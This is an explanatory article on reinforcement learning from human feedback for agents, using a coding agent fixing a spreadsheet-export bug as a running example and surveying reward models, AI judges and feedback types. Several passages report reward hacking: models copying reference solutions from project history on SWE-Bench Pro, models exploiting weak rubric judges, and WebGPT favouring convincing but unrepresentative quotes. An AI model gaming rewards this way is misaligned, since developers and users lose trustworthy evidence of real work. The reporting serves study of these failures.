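# Reinforcement learning from human feedback for training agents, and its limits in practice

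## How people's judgements train an agent

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its behaviour. People choose which of the model's attempts they prefer, or rate how good an attempt was. A second model learns to predict those judgements, and the first model then learns by trial and error to earn high scores from the second. Developers use RLHF when they can recognise good behaviour but cannot write a rule that identifies it. Researchers first applied it to simulated robots and video games, and it became widely known through chatbots. Developers can also apply it to agents, which are models that pursue a task through a sequence of actions, such as tool calls, edits, clicks or movements, and see the result of each.

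### A coding agent and a bug

Suppose customers of an online shop complain that the spreadsheet of their past orders always leaves out the last one. A developer asks a coding agent to fix the bug. The agent is a language model with tools for reading files, editing them and running commands in the shop's repository (the folder that holds a project's code and its history). It searches the code for the word "export" and opens the file it finds. It runs the existing tests, small programs that check the code, and they all pass because none covers this case. So it writes a new test that fails, finds a loop that stops one order too early, corrects the loop, runs the tests again and reports back to the developer.

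The vocabulary of reinforcement learning fits this episode fairly well. The *state* is the whole situation at one moment, including every file, the software on the machine and whatever the developer has in mind. The agent only ever has part of this, through its *observations*, which here are mostly the text that its tools return. An *action* is one search, edit, command or message, and the *policy* is the rule the agent uses to choose its next action. Here the policy is the language model itself, so training the agent means changing the model. A *trajectory* is the full record of the attempt, with every observation and action, and a *segment* is a short stretch of it. *daVinci-Dev* (2026), a project that trains models for software work, collects trajectories of this kind, with the tool calls, the test runs and the error messages that lead the agent to revise its edits.

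The *reward* is a number that scores how well the agent did. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy so that its trajectories collect more reward. The procedure works the same way wherever the number comes from, and it pushes the policy towards higher reward just as hard when the number is a poor measure of how well the agent did.

### Why the reward is hard to write

When an agent is asked to fix a bug, the obvious way to reward it is to check whether the tests pass. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* describes how a well-known benchmark of real bug reports does this with two sets of tests. One set fails on the broken code and has to pass after the fix. The other set already passes and has to keep passing, which shows that the fix has not broken unrelated parts of the program. A developer could give the agent one point when both sets pass and nothing otherwise.

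That is a usable reward, but it leaves out much of what the developer wanted. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, showed such fixes to the people who maintain the projects. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 AI-written contributions and would have rejected roughly half of the ones that passed the tests. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and could not revise their work after comments, so the share may well be different for current agents.

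Some of the gap comes from unwritten rules. *Agentic Synthesis against Counterexample-Supplemented Sketches* (2026) describes patches that follow the request, match the local style and pass the tests, but break a policy that only an expert in the business would know. The shop's accounts department, for example, might use software that reads the spreadsheet by column position. An agent that fixed the missing order and also tidied the columns would break the accounts without failing any test.

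Tests are also often so specific that they can reject correct solutions, as OpenAI found in the original version of the same benchmark. The problem persists in newer benchmarks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in a later one, SWE-Bench Pro, are broken. A pass-or-fail score also cannot distinguish between two trajectories that both succeed or two that both fail, as Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) point out in *SWE-RM*, so a one-line correction and a sprawling rewrite of the export code get the same score if both pass.

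The worst problem is that an agent can sometimes earn the reward without doing the work, which researchers call *reward hacking*. On SWE-Bench Pro, some models copied the correct solution from the project's history, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. This happened in an evaluation, but in training the same shortcut would have earned full reward, and the policy would have shifted towards using it.

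The developer could patch the reward by taking off points for long edits and adding some for new tests, but each addition is another stand-in for what the developer wants. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues warn in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) that rewards reworked to make learning easier often become easier to exploit in this way. Metz, Lindner and colleagues write in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that in many real problems, writing a valid reward is as hard as solving the problem. Yet a developer who could never write the formula can usually look at two fixes for the export bug and pick the one to keep, and RLHF relies on this ability.

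### The pipeline, step by step

Most current versions of reinforcement learning from human feedback follow the method described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). OpenAI used this method to turn GPT-3, a general text predictor, into InstructGPT, which follows instructions.

**An initial model.** Training starts from a language model that has already learned from a great deal of text. Ouyang and colleagues used a screening test to choose 40 contractors, hired them to write examples of good answers, and trained the model to imitate those answers on about 13,000 prompts. If the model never produced a sensible attempt, the people in the next step would have nothing useful to compare. For coding agents, the examples are whole trajectories, and developers often use an existing agent to produce them. *SWE-Trail* (2026) describes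 the common practice of sampling several attempts at each bug and keeping those that pass the tests or satisfy a judge.

**Collected judgements.** The model then produces several outputs for the same prompt, and raters (people whom the developer asks to judge behaviour for training) rank them. InstructGPT's set of rankings covered about 33,000 prompts. For the export bug, a rater might compare two finished fixes, two full trajectories or two segments. Raters could instead give a score, correct a line or explain in words what went wrong, and Metz and colleagues classify these types of feedback along nine dimensions. In practice, pairwise comparison, in which the rater chooses the better of two options, is so dominant that many writers treat RLHF as another name for learning from preferences. Metz and colleagues object that applications of human feedback are "often limited in scope and disregard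 human factors", meaning the abilities, limits and circumstances of the raters.

Reinforcement learning needs far more attempts than anyone has time to judge, so the developer trains a separate model, called a *reward model*, on the raters' judgements. It takes in an output and returns a single score, which is higher for outputs that the raters would probably prefer. The reward model can then score outputs the raters never saw. These scores are guesses, and their accuracy depends on how closely the new behaviour resembles what the raters judged.

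**Reinforcement learning against the reward model.** Finally, the model works through new tasks without human labels. InstructGPT was trained on about 31,000 prompts in this step. The model answered each prompt, the reward model scored the answer, and the training algorithm made high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. A coding agent would try to fix the export bug many times in disposable copies of the repository, and the reward model would score each attempt.

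Developers can then repeat the process by collecting new judgements of the improved model, training a new reward model and training the model further. Kaufmann and colleagues present this cycle as the general form of the method. Ouyang and colleagues also allowed for it, although most of their comparisons came from models that had only learned by imitation. They noted that the procedure had aligned their model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and researchers, and not to broader human values.

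Human feedback differs from several other signals that developers use, often in the same training run. A demonstration is a record of the task done well, which the model learns to imitate, whereas human feedback is a person's judgement of something the model did. A verifiable reward is a score that a program computes, such as the result of a test suite. An AI judge is a language model that scores behaviour in a person's place.

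### From game characters to language models

In early experiments in the 2000s, several groups let a person reward a robot or game character directly while it was learning, without a reward model. They assumed that people would give rewards in the way the algorithm was designed to handle. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, 2006) tested that assumption by asking 18 people to teach Sophie, a simulated robot in a kitchen, to bake a cake. The teachers could only drag the mouse up or down to send a positive or negative reward, either for the situation in general or for a particular object.

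All but one of the teachers succeeded, but they used rewards differently from the algorithm, which treated every reward as feedback on what had just happened. Fifteen of the 18 rewarded the bowl or the tray while it was still empty on the shelf, which makes sense only as a hint about what to pick up next. On average, 69.8% of a teacher's rewards were positive, and most teachers already favoured positive rewards in the first quarter of the session, well before Sophie was doing anything right. Some said afterwards that they thought she would learn better from encouragement. This is a small study of one game, but it is an early and quite direct sign that what a person means by a reward can differ from how the algorithm interprets it.

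*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) describes a system called TAMER. A trainer watches the agent and presses one key to approve and another to disapprove. TAMER fits a model that predicts the trainer's response to any action in any situation, and the agent takes the action with the highest prediction. Unlike ordinary reinforcement learning, TAMER does not add up expected approval over the future, because Knox and Stone assumed that an attentive trainer has already weighed the long-term effects before pressing a key. When the trainer presses nothing, the model does not change, since the trainer may have looked away or left because they were satisfied.

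Nine people trained TAMER agents to play Tetris, and by the third game the agents cleared 65.89 lines on average. A standard learning algorithm that Knox and Stone ran themselves reached about 30 lines after hundreds of games. Other programs eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but only after thousands of games, so human training made learning faster but did not produce the best final play. At least a quarter of the trainers could not program. The trainers also did not need to be able to do the task themselves, which Knox and Stone saw as an advantage over demonstrations. For example, a person who cannot fly a helicopter can still tell whether it is flying well.

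TAMER's weak point was timing. A Tetris agent placed less than one piece per second, slowly enough for a trainer to respond to each move. In a second task, 19 people trained a simulated car to rock its way up a hill. The agent acted about every 150 milliseconds, too fast for anyone to label each action, so TAMER spread each key press over the actions of the preceding 0.2 to 0.6 seconds. This worked, but it relied on the trainer approving of something the agent had done within the last second.

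In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues replaced live key presses with comparisons of clips one or two seconds long. They trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots, using human judgements of less than 1% of the agents' behaviour. In 2022, InstructGPT applied the approach to a broad range of written instructions. Contractors preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. That result did much to make RLHF a standard part of training language models.

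### What changes when the model acts

In each training episode, InstructGPT received one prompt, wrote one response and got one score. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a degenerate case of reinforcement learning, a decision problem with a single step. *Shattering the Agent-Environment Interface for Fine-Tuning Inclusive Language Models* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) counts each word fragment of the response as an action. Even then, each action changes only the text so far, and the rater can read all of the text before judging it.

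A coding agent may take dozens of actions before anyone checks its work, and a single verdict on the finished fix does not show which of those actions deserved it. *SWE-Trail* describes a bug in a Rust program where every earlier failed attempt had made an edit and then gone on reading files without running the tests. This habit is specific and correctable, but a mark of "failed" at the end of each attempt does not identify it.

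An agent's actions also have effects outside the conversation. Zhang and colleagues describe these actions as either bringing in new information or altering the environment, and say the agent cannot be certain of the result. A bad command can delete an order history, whereas a bad paragraph from a chatbot wastes some of the reader's time. These effects also make training more laborious, because each attempt needs a working copy of the software in which the agent's edits change the test results. *daVinci-Dev* criticizes simulated settings without live tests because a model trained in them learns the format of agent work but not what its edits did.

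A rater who sees only the final fix can't tell whether the agent found the fault or stumbled on a change that happened to work. The fix itself can also be hard to read. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows that agents' patches on SWE-bench Verified are consistently longer than the reference solutions. Even experts can approve poor fixes. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 fixes that coding agents wrote to make software faster and that maintainers had accepted. Nine of them brought no significant gain or made the program slower, and nearly half changed how the program behaved on inputs that its tests didn't cover. A reward model trained on those acceptances would have learned to score such fixes highly.

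Feedback on an agent also tends to arrive late. Knox and Stone ended their paper by asking how TAMER would have to change for tasks where some of the behaviour is hidden or its results are delayed. A coding agent's work usually has both features. The developer at the shop may approve the export fix within minutes, but the accounts department discovers the shuffled columns at the end of the month, when the approval may already be in the training data.

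## What human feedback has been used for, and when a task needs it

Most of the well-known attempts to train agents on human judgements date from 2017 to 2022, before language-model agents came into wide use. In the first of these, Christiano and colleagues trained agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) taught a language model to answer questions with a web browser. In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), DeepMind trained agents to follow people's instructions in a simulated playhouse. Teams in the MineRL BASALT competition built agents for Minecraft tasks that had no reward function. *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) covers the first round, and *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with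 Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) covers the second.

| Task | Length of an episode | Feedback used in training | Amount | Who gave it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated control tasks (2017) | Judged in clips of 1–2 seconds | Pairwise comparisons | 700 per task | Mostly contractors | Nearly matched training on the true reward |
| Seven Atari games (2017) | Judged in clips of 1–2 seconds | Pairwise comparisons | 5,500 per game | Contractors | Matched or beat training on the true reward in some games, but never passed the first level of Qbert |
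| Answering questions with a browser (WebGPT, 2021) | Up to 100 browsing actions | Demonstrations, then pairwise comparisons of answers | About 21,500 comparisons | Contractors | People preferred its answers to the demonstrators' 56% of the time |
| Following instructions in a playhouse (2022) | 5 minutes | Demonstrations, then marks at moments of progress or error | 5.1 million marks | Raters watching recordings | 89% success in live sessions with people |
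| Four Minecraft tasks (BASALT, 2021 and 2022) | 3–12 minutes | Any kind, but mostly demonstrations and labelled images | Up to 10 hours of live feedback per team | Contractors | The best agents beat simple imitation but stayed far behind people |

### A browser, a playhouse and Minecraft

WebGPT answered questions using a text-only browser. At each step the model read a summary of the question and the current page, then issued a command, such as running a search, following a link or quoting a passage. When it stopped browsing, it wrote an answer from the passages it had quoted. Nakano and colleagues first trained it to imitate about 6,000 sessions of people using the same browser. Contractors then compared pairs of answers, each with its references.

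The references made this judging feasible because a contractor can see fairly quickly whether a quoted passage supports a claim, while checking a technical answer from scratch takes expertise and a lot of research. But Nakano and colleagues point out that this also rewards the model for picking passages that will convince the contractor, even if they misrepresent the evidence as a whole. The contractors also compared only the answers and references, so they gave no separate feedback on the searches and clicks that led to them.

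The comparisons helped more when used for *best-of-n sampling* than for reinforcement learning. In best-of-n sampling, the imitation-trained model attempts the same question several times and the reward model picks which answer to keep. People preferred the best of 64 answers to a single answer from the imitation-trained model 68% of the time, compared with 58% for the model trained with reinforcement learning. Combining the two methods added little. Nakano and colleagues suggest that with 64 attempts, the model can visit many more websites and choose among them with hindsight. They also note that the reward model had learned mostly from answers by the imitation and best-of-n models, which may have made it easier for reinforcement learning to exploit.

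The best-of-64 model produced the 56% result in the table. Imitation alone would not normally get past 50%, so the model probably learned something from the human judgements that it had not learned from the demonstrations. Its answers also beat the top-voted Reddit answers to the same questions 69% of the time. But best-of-64 only works when the agent can discard the other 63 attempts. A browser that can only search and follow links allows this, and so does a coding agent working in 64 disposable copies of a repository, but an agent that sends emails can't take back the ones it has sent.

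In DeepMind's playhouse, a person gave an agent tasks, such as putting a tissue roll in the bathtub, or asked it questions about the room. The agent had first learned by imitating human players. Raters then watched recordings and marked about 14 moments per episode when it got closer to the goal or made a mistake.

The developers avoided the usual pairwise comparisons because two free-form episodes, with different rooms and requests, have too little in common to compare. Instead, they treated each click as a comparison within one episode, so a positive mark meant the rater preferred the later moment to the earlier one. They expected the same difficulty with physical robots, since someone has to put everything back before a second attempt can start from the same position. In the one robotics study they cite, Cabi and colleagues (2019) had people sketch a curve of the robot's progress over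 a recorded attempt.

The 89% success rate was about 93% of what human players achieved in the same role. A control experiment is more useful for choosing a reward. DeepMind trained another version of the agent on hand-written rewards for six simple tasks, such as lifting an object or counting, and it did well on those tasks but poorly on requests from people. Six tasks is a very small set, and a much larger collection of scripted tasks might have worked better, but the result is direct evidence that an agent can do well on the tasks a program checks and still do poorly on what people ask for.

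DeepMind trained the agent by replaying recorded instructions while it acted freely, because practising with live people would have been impractical. A recording can't answer a clarifying question, so the agent had little chance to learn when to ask one, a gap that matters for agents in general. The developers also worried that raters mark what is easy to judge in the moment. An agent trained on such marks might avoid a step that looks like a mistake but later proves necessary.

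The BASALT competition was less encouraging. The tasks were to find a cave, build a waterfall and take a scenic picture of it, pen animals beside a village house, and build a new house in the style of the village. Teams could use any method, and the organisers then retrained the leading entries with at most four days of computing and ten hours of human feedback.

In 2021 the winning team combined hand-written rules with a classifier trained on about 82,000 labelled images, and the runner-up used imitation alone. The third-placed team planned to learn from preferences but ran short of time, so it generated the labels by rule. For example, it always ranked clips of people above clips of the agent, and it ranked later clips above earlier ones. Its reward model predicted these labels with over 80% accuracy on all four tasks, but training on it did not visibly improve the agent, and the team left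 it out. The result is little evidence about human feedback, because no person made those judgements, but it shows that a reward model can predict its labels well and still be useless for training.

A partly scripted agent won again in 2022, with an average score of 0.73 on a normalised scale. Two teams that built their entries around preference learning won research prizes but scored −0.36 and −0.38, slightly below the organisers' imitation baseline at −0.32. Two expert human players scored 2.17 and 2.43. I would not read much into the gap between −0.32 and −0.38. Ten hours of feedback is also very little compared with DeepMind's 5.1 million marks, and one of the two teams had to spend much of its effort getting incompatible software to work together. BASALT is better evidence that RLHF for agents is hard to do with few resources than that it doesn't work.

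### How narrow this record is

These episodes lasted at most 12 minutes or, in WebGPT's case, 100 browsing actions. Current coding agents can make hundreds of tool calls on one task. The settings were games, simulators and a read-only browser, so hardly anyone had to judge whether a side effect was acceptable. The closest case was BASALT's instruction not to harm the village.

The feedback was also narrow. Except in BASALT, where teams could choose the type of feedback, every project in the table turned people's judgements into comparisons, including DeepMind's, which collected clicks. WebGPT's contractors could record more detailed annotations, but the training used only their overall verdicts.

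Researchers also stopped collecting feedback before anyone used the agents for their own purposes. DeepMind came closest to a continuing process. For the task of building a tower, it collected 55,000 episodes, trained a new agent, collected 66,000 more episodes with that agent and trained again. The second agent scored better than people on that task, but the work stayed within the research project.

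### How developers train agents now

In recent technical reports, programs and AI judges do most of the scoring. In *Agentic RL*, an overview of current practice, Wolfe explains that the reward usually depends on the final outcome, often with additional rewards for individual steps.

Developers turn first to **verifiable rewards** when a program can check the result. *GLM-5* (2026), a report on a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, describes more than 10,000 environments built from real software problems, along with terminal tasks and multi-step searches. So programs can now check the answers to some web search tasks, whereas WebGPT relied on human comparisons. The *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes checks on whether the agent called its tools correctly and left the database in the right state. An AI judge then assesses whether that final state is what the user wanted.

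Developers can also compute rewards for how the agent works, but these need care. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) gives the example of Kimi K2.5, in which one agent divides a task among several others. Its reward has the form:

reward = task outcome + λ₁ × speedup from parallel work + λ₂ × completion by the other agents

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ start above zero to encourage the agent to try dividing the work. They shrink to zero during training because otherwise the agent could collect reward by starting helpers it didn't need.

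**AI judges with rubrics** score tasks that no program can check. A rubric is a list of criteria, often written for one task. *KLong* (2026) uses a language model with rubrics to reward agents on long tasks based on research papers. Its developers confirmed that this judge ranked three models in the same order as the benchmark's original judge. The original judge is also a language model, so the check doesn't show that people would agree. *RUBAS* (2026) applies rubrics to agent safety, where a single pass-or-fail score is too coarse.

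Rubrics are a poor substitute for tests that already exist. In preliminary experiments for *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026), rubrics from a fairly weak model did not work as well as test results as a reward for coding agents. The developers then had a stronger model write rubrics by comparing attempts whose test results it was given. After they tuned the weight of each criterion, the rubrics picked the better of two attempts 72.88% of the time, up from 66.41%. The rubrics still misjudged more than a quarter of the pairs, but they are useful for scoring an unfinished attempt, when no test can run yet.

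**Written principles** are more general than rubrics. They set rules for a whole class of situations, such as "do not change files unrelated to the request", and an AI judge can apply them to tasks that their writers never saw. Anthropic popularised this approach for chatbots in 2022 as constitutional AI. For coding agents, the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), from the code-editor company Cursor, describes a reward based on correctness, succinctness and conformance to software engineering principles. Principles are easy to revise, but someone still has to decide what they mean in hard cases.

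The Cursor report also shows how much human attention goes into an automated reward. Cursor's developers added rewards for coding style and communication, and penalties for habits such as creating a to-do list and leaving it unfinished. They watched the model during training and added more rewards when new problems appeared, such as when it began to leave long stretches of its reasoning in code comments. Someone had to notice this behavior and decide that it was bad, but fixing it didn't require people to rate thousands of the model's attempts.

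### Where AI judges agree with people

An AI judge can replace human raters if it agrees with them often enough. In *iOSWorld* (2026), a benchmark for phone agents, four annotators reviewed 128 attempts by one strong model. In 89% of cases, the AI judge agreed with them about whether the attempt succeeded. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.77.

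This may be close to the ceiling, because people don't always agree with each other either. For *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), nine graduate students labelled 931 phone-agent trajectories as successes or failures. Before discussing their differences, any two of them agreed 88.4% of the time on average. The tasks differed from those in *iOSWorld*, so the comparison is only rough.

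Agreement between AI judges and people is higher on narrow questions. *iPrefBench* (2026) tests whether phone agents respect a user's personal preferences, and its AI judge agreed with people on 95.7% of individual criteria across 100 trajectories. Only one person labelled each trajectory, so the study did not measure how often two people would agree. Agreement can be lower for weaker agents. On 32 attempts by a smaller model in *iOSWorld*, kappa was 0.66 for a judge from another company and slightly lower for a judge from the agent's own model family.

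These studies mostly test whether a judge applies given criteria as people do, which is easier than knowing what the criteria should be. For *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), three experts labelled 100 trajectories without seeing the AI judge's verdicts, but they used the same instructions and completion criteria as the judge. This is a sensible way to test the judge, but it can't show whether users would reject any of those criteria.

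There is less evidence on how an agent reached its result. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) asks a judge to decide, for every step, which subgoal the agent was pursuing and whether it made progress. Because there are hundreds of steps and tens of subgoals, designing a workable judge took extensive experiments. In *AgentRewardBench* (2025), experts marked success, side effects and repetitive loops in web agents' trajectories, but the benchmark ranks judges mainly by how well they agree with the experts on success.

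Even a judge that agrees with people on a fixed set of trajectories may fail as a reward, because training pushes the policy towards the judge's mistakes. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and scientific tasks and checked the results with three other AI judges. When the training judge was weak, much of the apparent improvement did not carry over to the other judges, and the models exploited the training judge more as training went on. For example, they learned to get full credit for satisfying only part of a criterion.

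Stronger judges reduced this problem but could not make up for gaps in the rubric. Judges that used the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original. Mahmoud and colleagues did not study agents. Their reference judges were also models, so the result doesn't show what people would have preferred, but it is a good reason to have people review outputs without seeing the rubric.

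### Deciding for the coding agent

For the export bug, the developer can list what a good fix involves and how to check each item. Tests can confirm that the last order now appears and that the rest of the shop still works. Once someone in accounts has explained why column order matters, one test can confirm that it hasn't changed, so there is no need to collect thousands of judgements about it.

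The size of the change is harder to judge. A program can count edited lines, but some bugs need large changes, so a fixed limit would penalize good work. Cursor faced a similar problem with its agent's time and effort. It used a penalty that rises quickly at first and then flattens out, so that extra work is penalized more on an easy task than on a long one. An AI judge with a rubric could assess whether each edit contributes to the fix and also apply the shop's written style rules.

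Some goals remain that neither a test nor a rubric captures well:

- **Whether the agent understood the request.** Perhaps the shop leaves out the latest order on purpose until the payment clears, and the developer only wanted an explanation. Real requests leave a lot unsaid. In Cursor's internal benchmark, which draws on its engineers' own sessions, the median task description is 390 characters long, against 1,185 to 3,055 in the public benchmarks it compares. An AI judge that sees only the same short message has to guess at the missing part just as the agent did.
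- **Taste.** Two correct fixes can differ in how easy they are to read and maintain. *GLM-5* describes using expert-written responses as models of style in general conversation, because training only on machine-written ones tends to produce verbose and formulaic text.
- **Acceptable side effects.** A program can list every file and record that the agent changed. Whether a change is harmless depends on who relies on the old version, and the answer may not be in the repository.
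- **When to ask or stop.** A question about unpaid orders could save an afternoon's work, but a question before every edit would make the agent useless. The right balance depends on the developer's patience and on the cost of a mistake.

Developers can automate parts of this list as well. Cursor tests how its model handles ambiguous prompts and interruptions, and whether it leaves the code alone when a user has only asked a question. Its staff choose the cases and write the scoring rubrics. So even when a goal is hard to test, people need only set the standard and check that the automated judge applies it as they would, rather than judge every attempt themselves.

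A small trial can show whether an AI judge is enough. The developer could ask two or three colleagues to judge about 100 of the agent's trajectories without seeing the AI judge's rubric or verdicts. If the colleagues disagree with each other, collecting more judgements will mostly record that disagreement, so they should first settle what they want. If they agree with each other but not with the AI judge, the simplest remedy is to find the missing criterion and add it to the rubric. Human feedback is worth collecting at scale when the colleagues consistently agree on which attempt is better but can't write a rubric that reproduces their choices. If the AI judge already matches them, the developer can train on its scores but should repeat the trial during training, because agreement on the first 100 trajectories is weak evidence of how well the AI judge will assess behaviour the agent has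 yet to learn.

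## Choosing what kind of feedback to ask for

A developer collecting human judgements has to choose what to ask people for. Each type of feedback gives the agent different information and takes a different amount of the person's time.

### Nine ways in which feedback differs

Metz and colleagues based their nine dimensions on a survey of 141 papers. Intent, expression and engagement concern the person giving the feedback. Relation, content level and actuality determine what the interface must record. Time span, choice set and exclusivity affect how a reward model can use the feedback.

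The export fix that also rearranged the spreadsheet's columns illustrates these dimensions. Suppose the repository contains a short file describing the format that the accounts software expects, and the agent never opened it. The developer looks at the change and writes, "You should have checked the file first."

| Dimension | Possibilities | The developer's remark |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Evaluate the behaviour, instruct the agent, describe something relevant, or no intention | Instructs, and criticises by implication |
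| Expression | Explicit (already a usable value, such as a click) or implicit (needs interpretation) | Implicit |
| Engagement | Reactive (the system asked) or proactive (the person volunteered it) | Proactive |
| Relation to other targets | Absolute (about one thing) or relative (compares things) | Relative: contrasts what the agent did with what it should have done |
| Content level | A particular instance, a general feature of behaviour, or the circumstances of the feedback itself | An instance, though perhaps also a general habit |
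| Actuality | Behaviour the person observed or a hypothetical case | Hypothetical: the agent never checked the file |
| Time span | One step, a segment, a whole episode or the agent's behaviour in general | A short segment around the edit to the columns |
| Size of the choice set | Two options, several, or no practical limit | No practical limit: the developer could have written anything |
| Exclusivity | The only signal or one of several | One of several: there are also test results |

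The entry for expression is implicit, even though the developer wrote the sentence on purpose. Metz and colleagues define explicit feedback partly as deliberate, but they class ordinary language as implicit because a program has to interpret it before a reward model can use it. For anyone building a system, whether feedback needs interpretation is a more useful test than whether it was deliberate.

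What a lack of comment means depends on how engaged the person was. The developer was free to comment on anything and complained only about the file, which is weak evidence that they accepted the corrected loop, but they may not have looked at it. This ambiguity doesn't arise when a rater has to score every step.

### Turning a remark into a target and a value

Metz and colleagues also describe formally how feedback becomes something an agent can learn from. The interface records a *measurement*, such as a click, a sentence or the position of a slider. A translation step then turns the measurement into a *target*, which is the behaviour that the feedback is about, and a *value*, which is a number or a relation such as "better than":

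measurement → (target, value)

If the developer had clicked a thumbs-down button, the feedback would be trivial to translate. Its target would be the whole attempt and its value would be −1.

The written remark takes more work. The program has to identify the file the developer meant and recognize that "first" means before rearranging the columns. It can then construct a target with two segments, one in which the agent rearranged the columns immediately and an imagined one in which it read the format file first. The value assigned to this target is that the imagined segment is better.

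A cruder translation would use a sentiment classifier, a program that labels text as negative, neutral or positive. Metz and colleagues mention this as a simple way to turn language into a value of −1, 0 or +1. It would reduce the remark to a thumbs-down, and much of its content would disappear:

- **Where the mistake was.** The agent also found the faulty loop, wrote a test and corrected the code. A score of −1 for the whole attempt counts against all of that work.
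- **What to do instead.** The agent would have to discover by trial and error that opening the format file helps.
- **How far the lesson extends.** The developer objected to an edit made without reading the relevant file, which could happen in any part of the repository. A thumbs-down on one export fix gives little reason to change how the agent works elsewhere.

A reward model could still learn from thumbs-down clicks that developers dislike attempts in which the agent never opens the format file, but it might need hundreds of attempts to learn what the developer wrote in one sentence.

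With the richer translation, the program might pick the wrong file, or reward attempts that open the right file and then ignore its contents. The preferred behaviour also never happened, so nobody knows whether reading the file would have prevented the mistake. For a coding agent, the developer can check this by rerunning the task in a disposable copy of the repository with the format file already open.

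### What each type offers and what it costs

| Type of feedback | What the agent can learn | What is missing | Cost to the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Which of two attempts is better | How much better, and whether either is good | One click, but two attempts to study |
| Rating | Roughly how good one attempt is | Differences between attempts with the same rating | One attempt to study, and a scale to apply consistently |
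| Correction | A better version of something the agent did | Whether the rest of the attempt was good | Finding the fault and knowing a remedy |
| Demonstration | A complete example of good behaviour | What to do in situations the example never reaches | Doing the task, often with expert skill |
| Stated rule | Guidance for many situations, including new ones | How to handle exceptions and conflicts between rules | Careful thought, but only once per rule |
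| Involuntary reaction | Frequent hints that something bothered or surprised the person | What caused the reaction and what would have been better | Almost no effort, but someone has to record it |

Involuntary reactions include facial expressions, eye movements and the electrical signals the brain produces when a person notices an error. Metz and colleagues also include actions people take without meaning to teach, such as cleaning up after a household robot. A developer who quietly puts the columns back in order does much the same thing.

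*MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) shows some of these gaps in a simulation where an agent had to cross a small grid. The researchers estimated the reward for each square from one type of feedback at a time. With two demonstrations, the estimates had low uncertainty along the expert's route and high uncertainty nearly everywhere else. With 256 comparisons, the estimates covered more of the grid but were high for some non-goal squares that the agent often passed through. With 128 ratings, the estimates identified the goal but gave little information about the squares around it.

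The researchers also simulated a supervisor who stopped the agent when it had performed badly for too long. The agent could learn from these stops which areas were dangerous, but little about where to go instead. Users of coding agents interrupt them often, so this type of feedback probably deserves more attention than it gets.

### Treating all feedback as a choice

To learn from several of these types of feedback, an agent needs a common way to interpret them. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, propose treating every piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options. The agent then infers which reward would make that choice sensible. To do this, it needs to know the options and the behaviour each one stands for. Jeon and colleagues call this link between options and behaviour *grounding*.

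A comparison fits easily because the options are two attempts the person has seen. For a demonstration, the options are all the trajectories the person could have shown. When the developer presses a stop button, the options are stopping the agent, which stands for the attempt as it is at that moment, and letting it continue, which stands for what the agent was about to do.

Approval and disapproval are less obviously choices. People tend to reward an agent according to how well it does relative to their expectations, so Jeon and colleagues treat disapproval as choosing the behaviour the person expected over the behaviour they saw. On this reading, the same fix could get a thumbs-up from a developer who expected little and a thumbs-down from one who expected more.

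The formalism assumes that people usually choose the option with the higher reward but sometimes make mistakes:

P(c) = exp(β × r(c)) / Σ exp(β × r(c′))

Here P(c) is the probability that the person chooses option c, and r(c) is the reward of the behaviour that c stands for. The sum in the denominator runs over all the options c′. β measures how reliable the person is. At β = 0 they choose at random, and when β is large they almost always choose the best option. With two options, this is the standard formula for learning from pairwise comparisons.

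Suppose the developer presses stop while the agent is rearranging the columns, and the learner's prior probability that the change is harmful is 50%. Stopping has a reward of 0, and continuing has a reward of −2 if the change is harmful and +1 if it is harmless. With β = 1, the developer would press stop 88% of the time in the harmful case and 27% of the time in the harmless one, so the press raises the learner's probability of harm to 77%. With β = 0.1, which models the developer as much less reliable, the same press raises it only to 54%.

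This calculation relies on strong assumptions about people:

- **They judge by a single reward, and they make costly mistakes less often than trivial ones.** Jeon and colleagues show that their formula adds the fewest further assumptions if all the learner knows is how far people fall short of the best option on average. That is a good argument for using it when little is known, but it isn't evidence that people choose this way. A tired rater who approves everything does not.
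- **The learner knows which options they had in mind.** If the developer stopped the agent because they needed the computer for a meeting, the learner will draw a false conclusion about the columns.
- **Given the reward, each piece of feedback is independent of the others.** An annoyed developer who clicks thumbs-down five times over one mistake would count as five separate witnesses.

Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that a learner with a wrong model of the person could end up with a worse reward than a designer would have written by hand.

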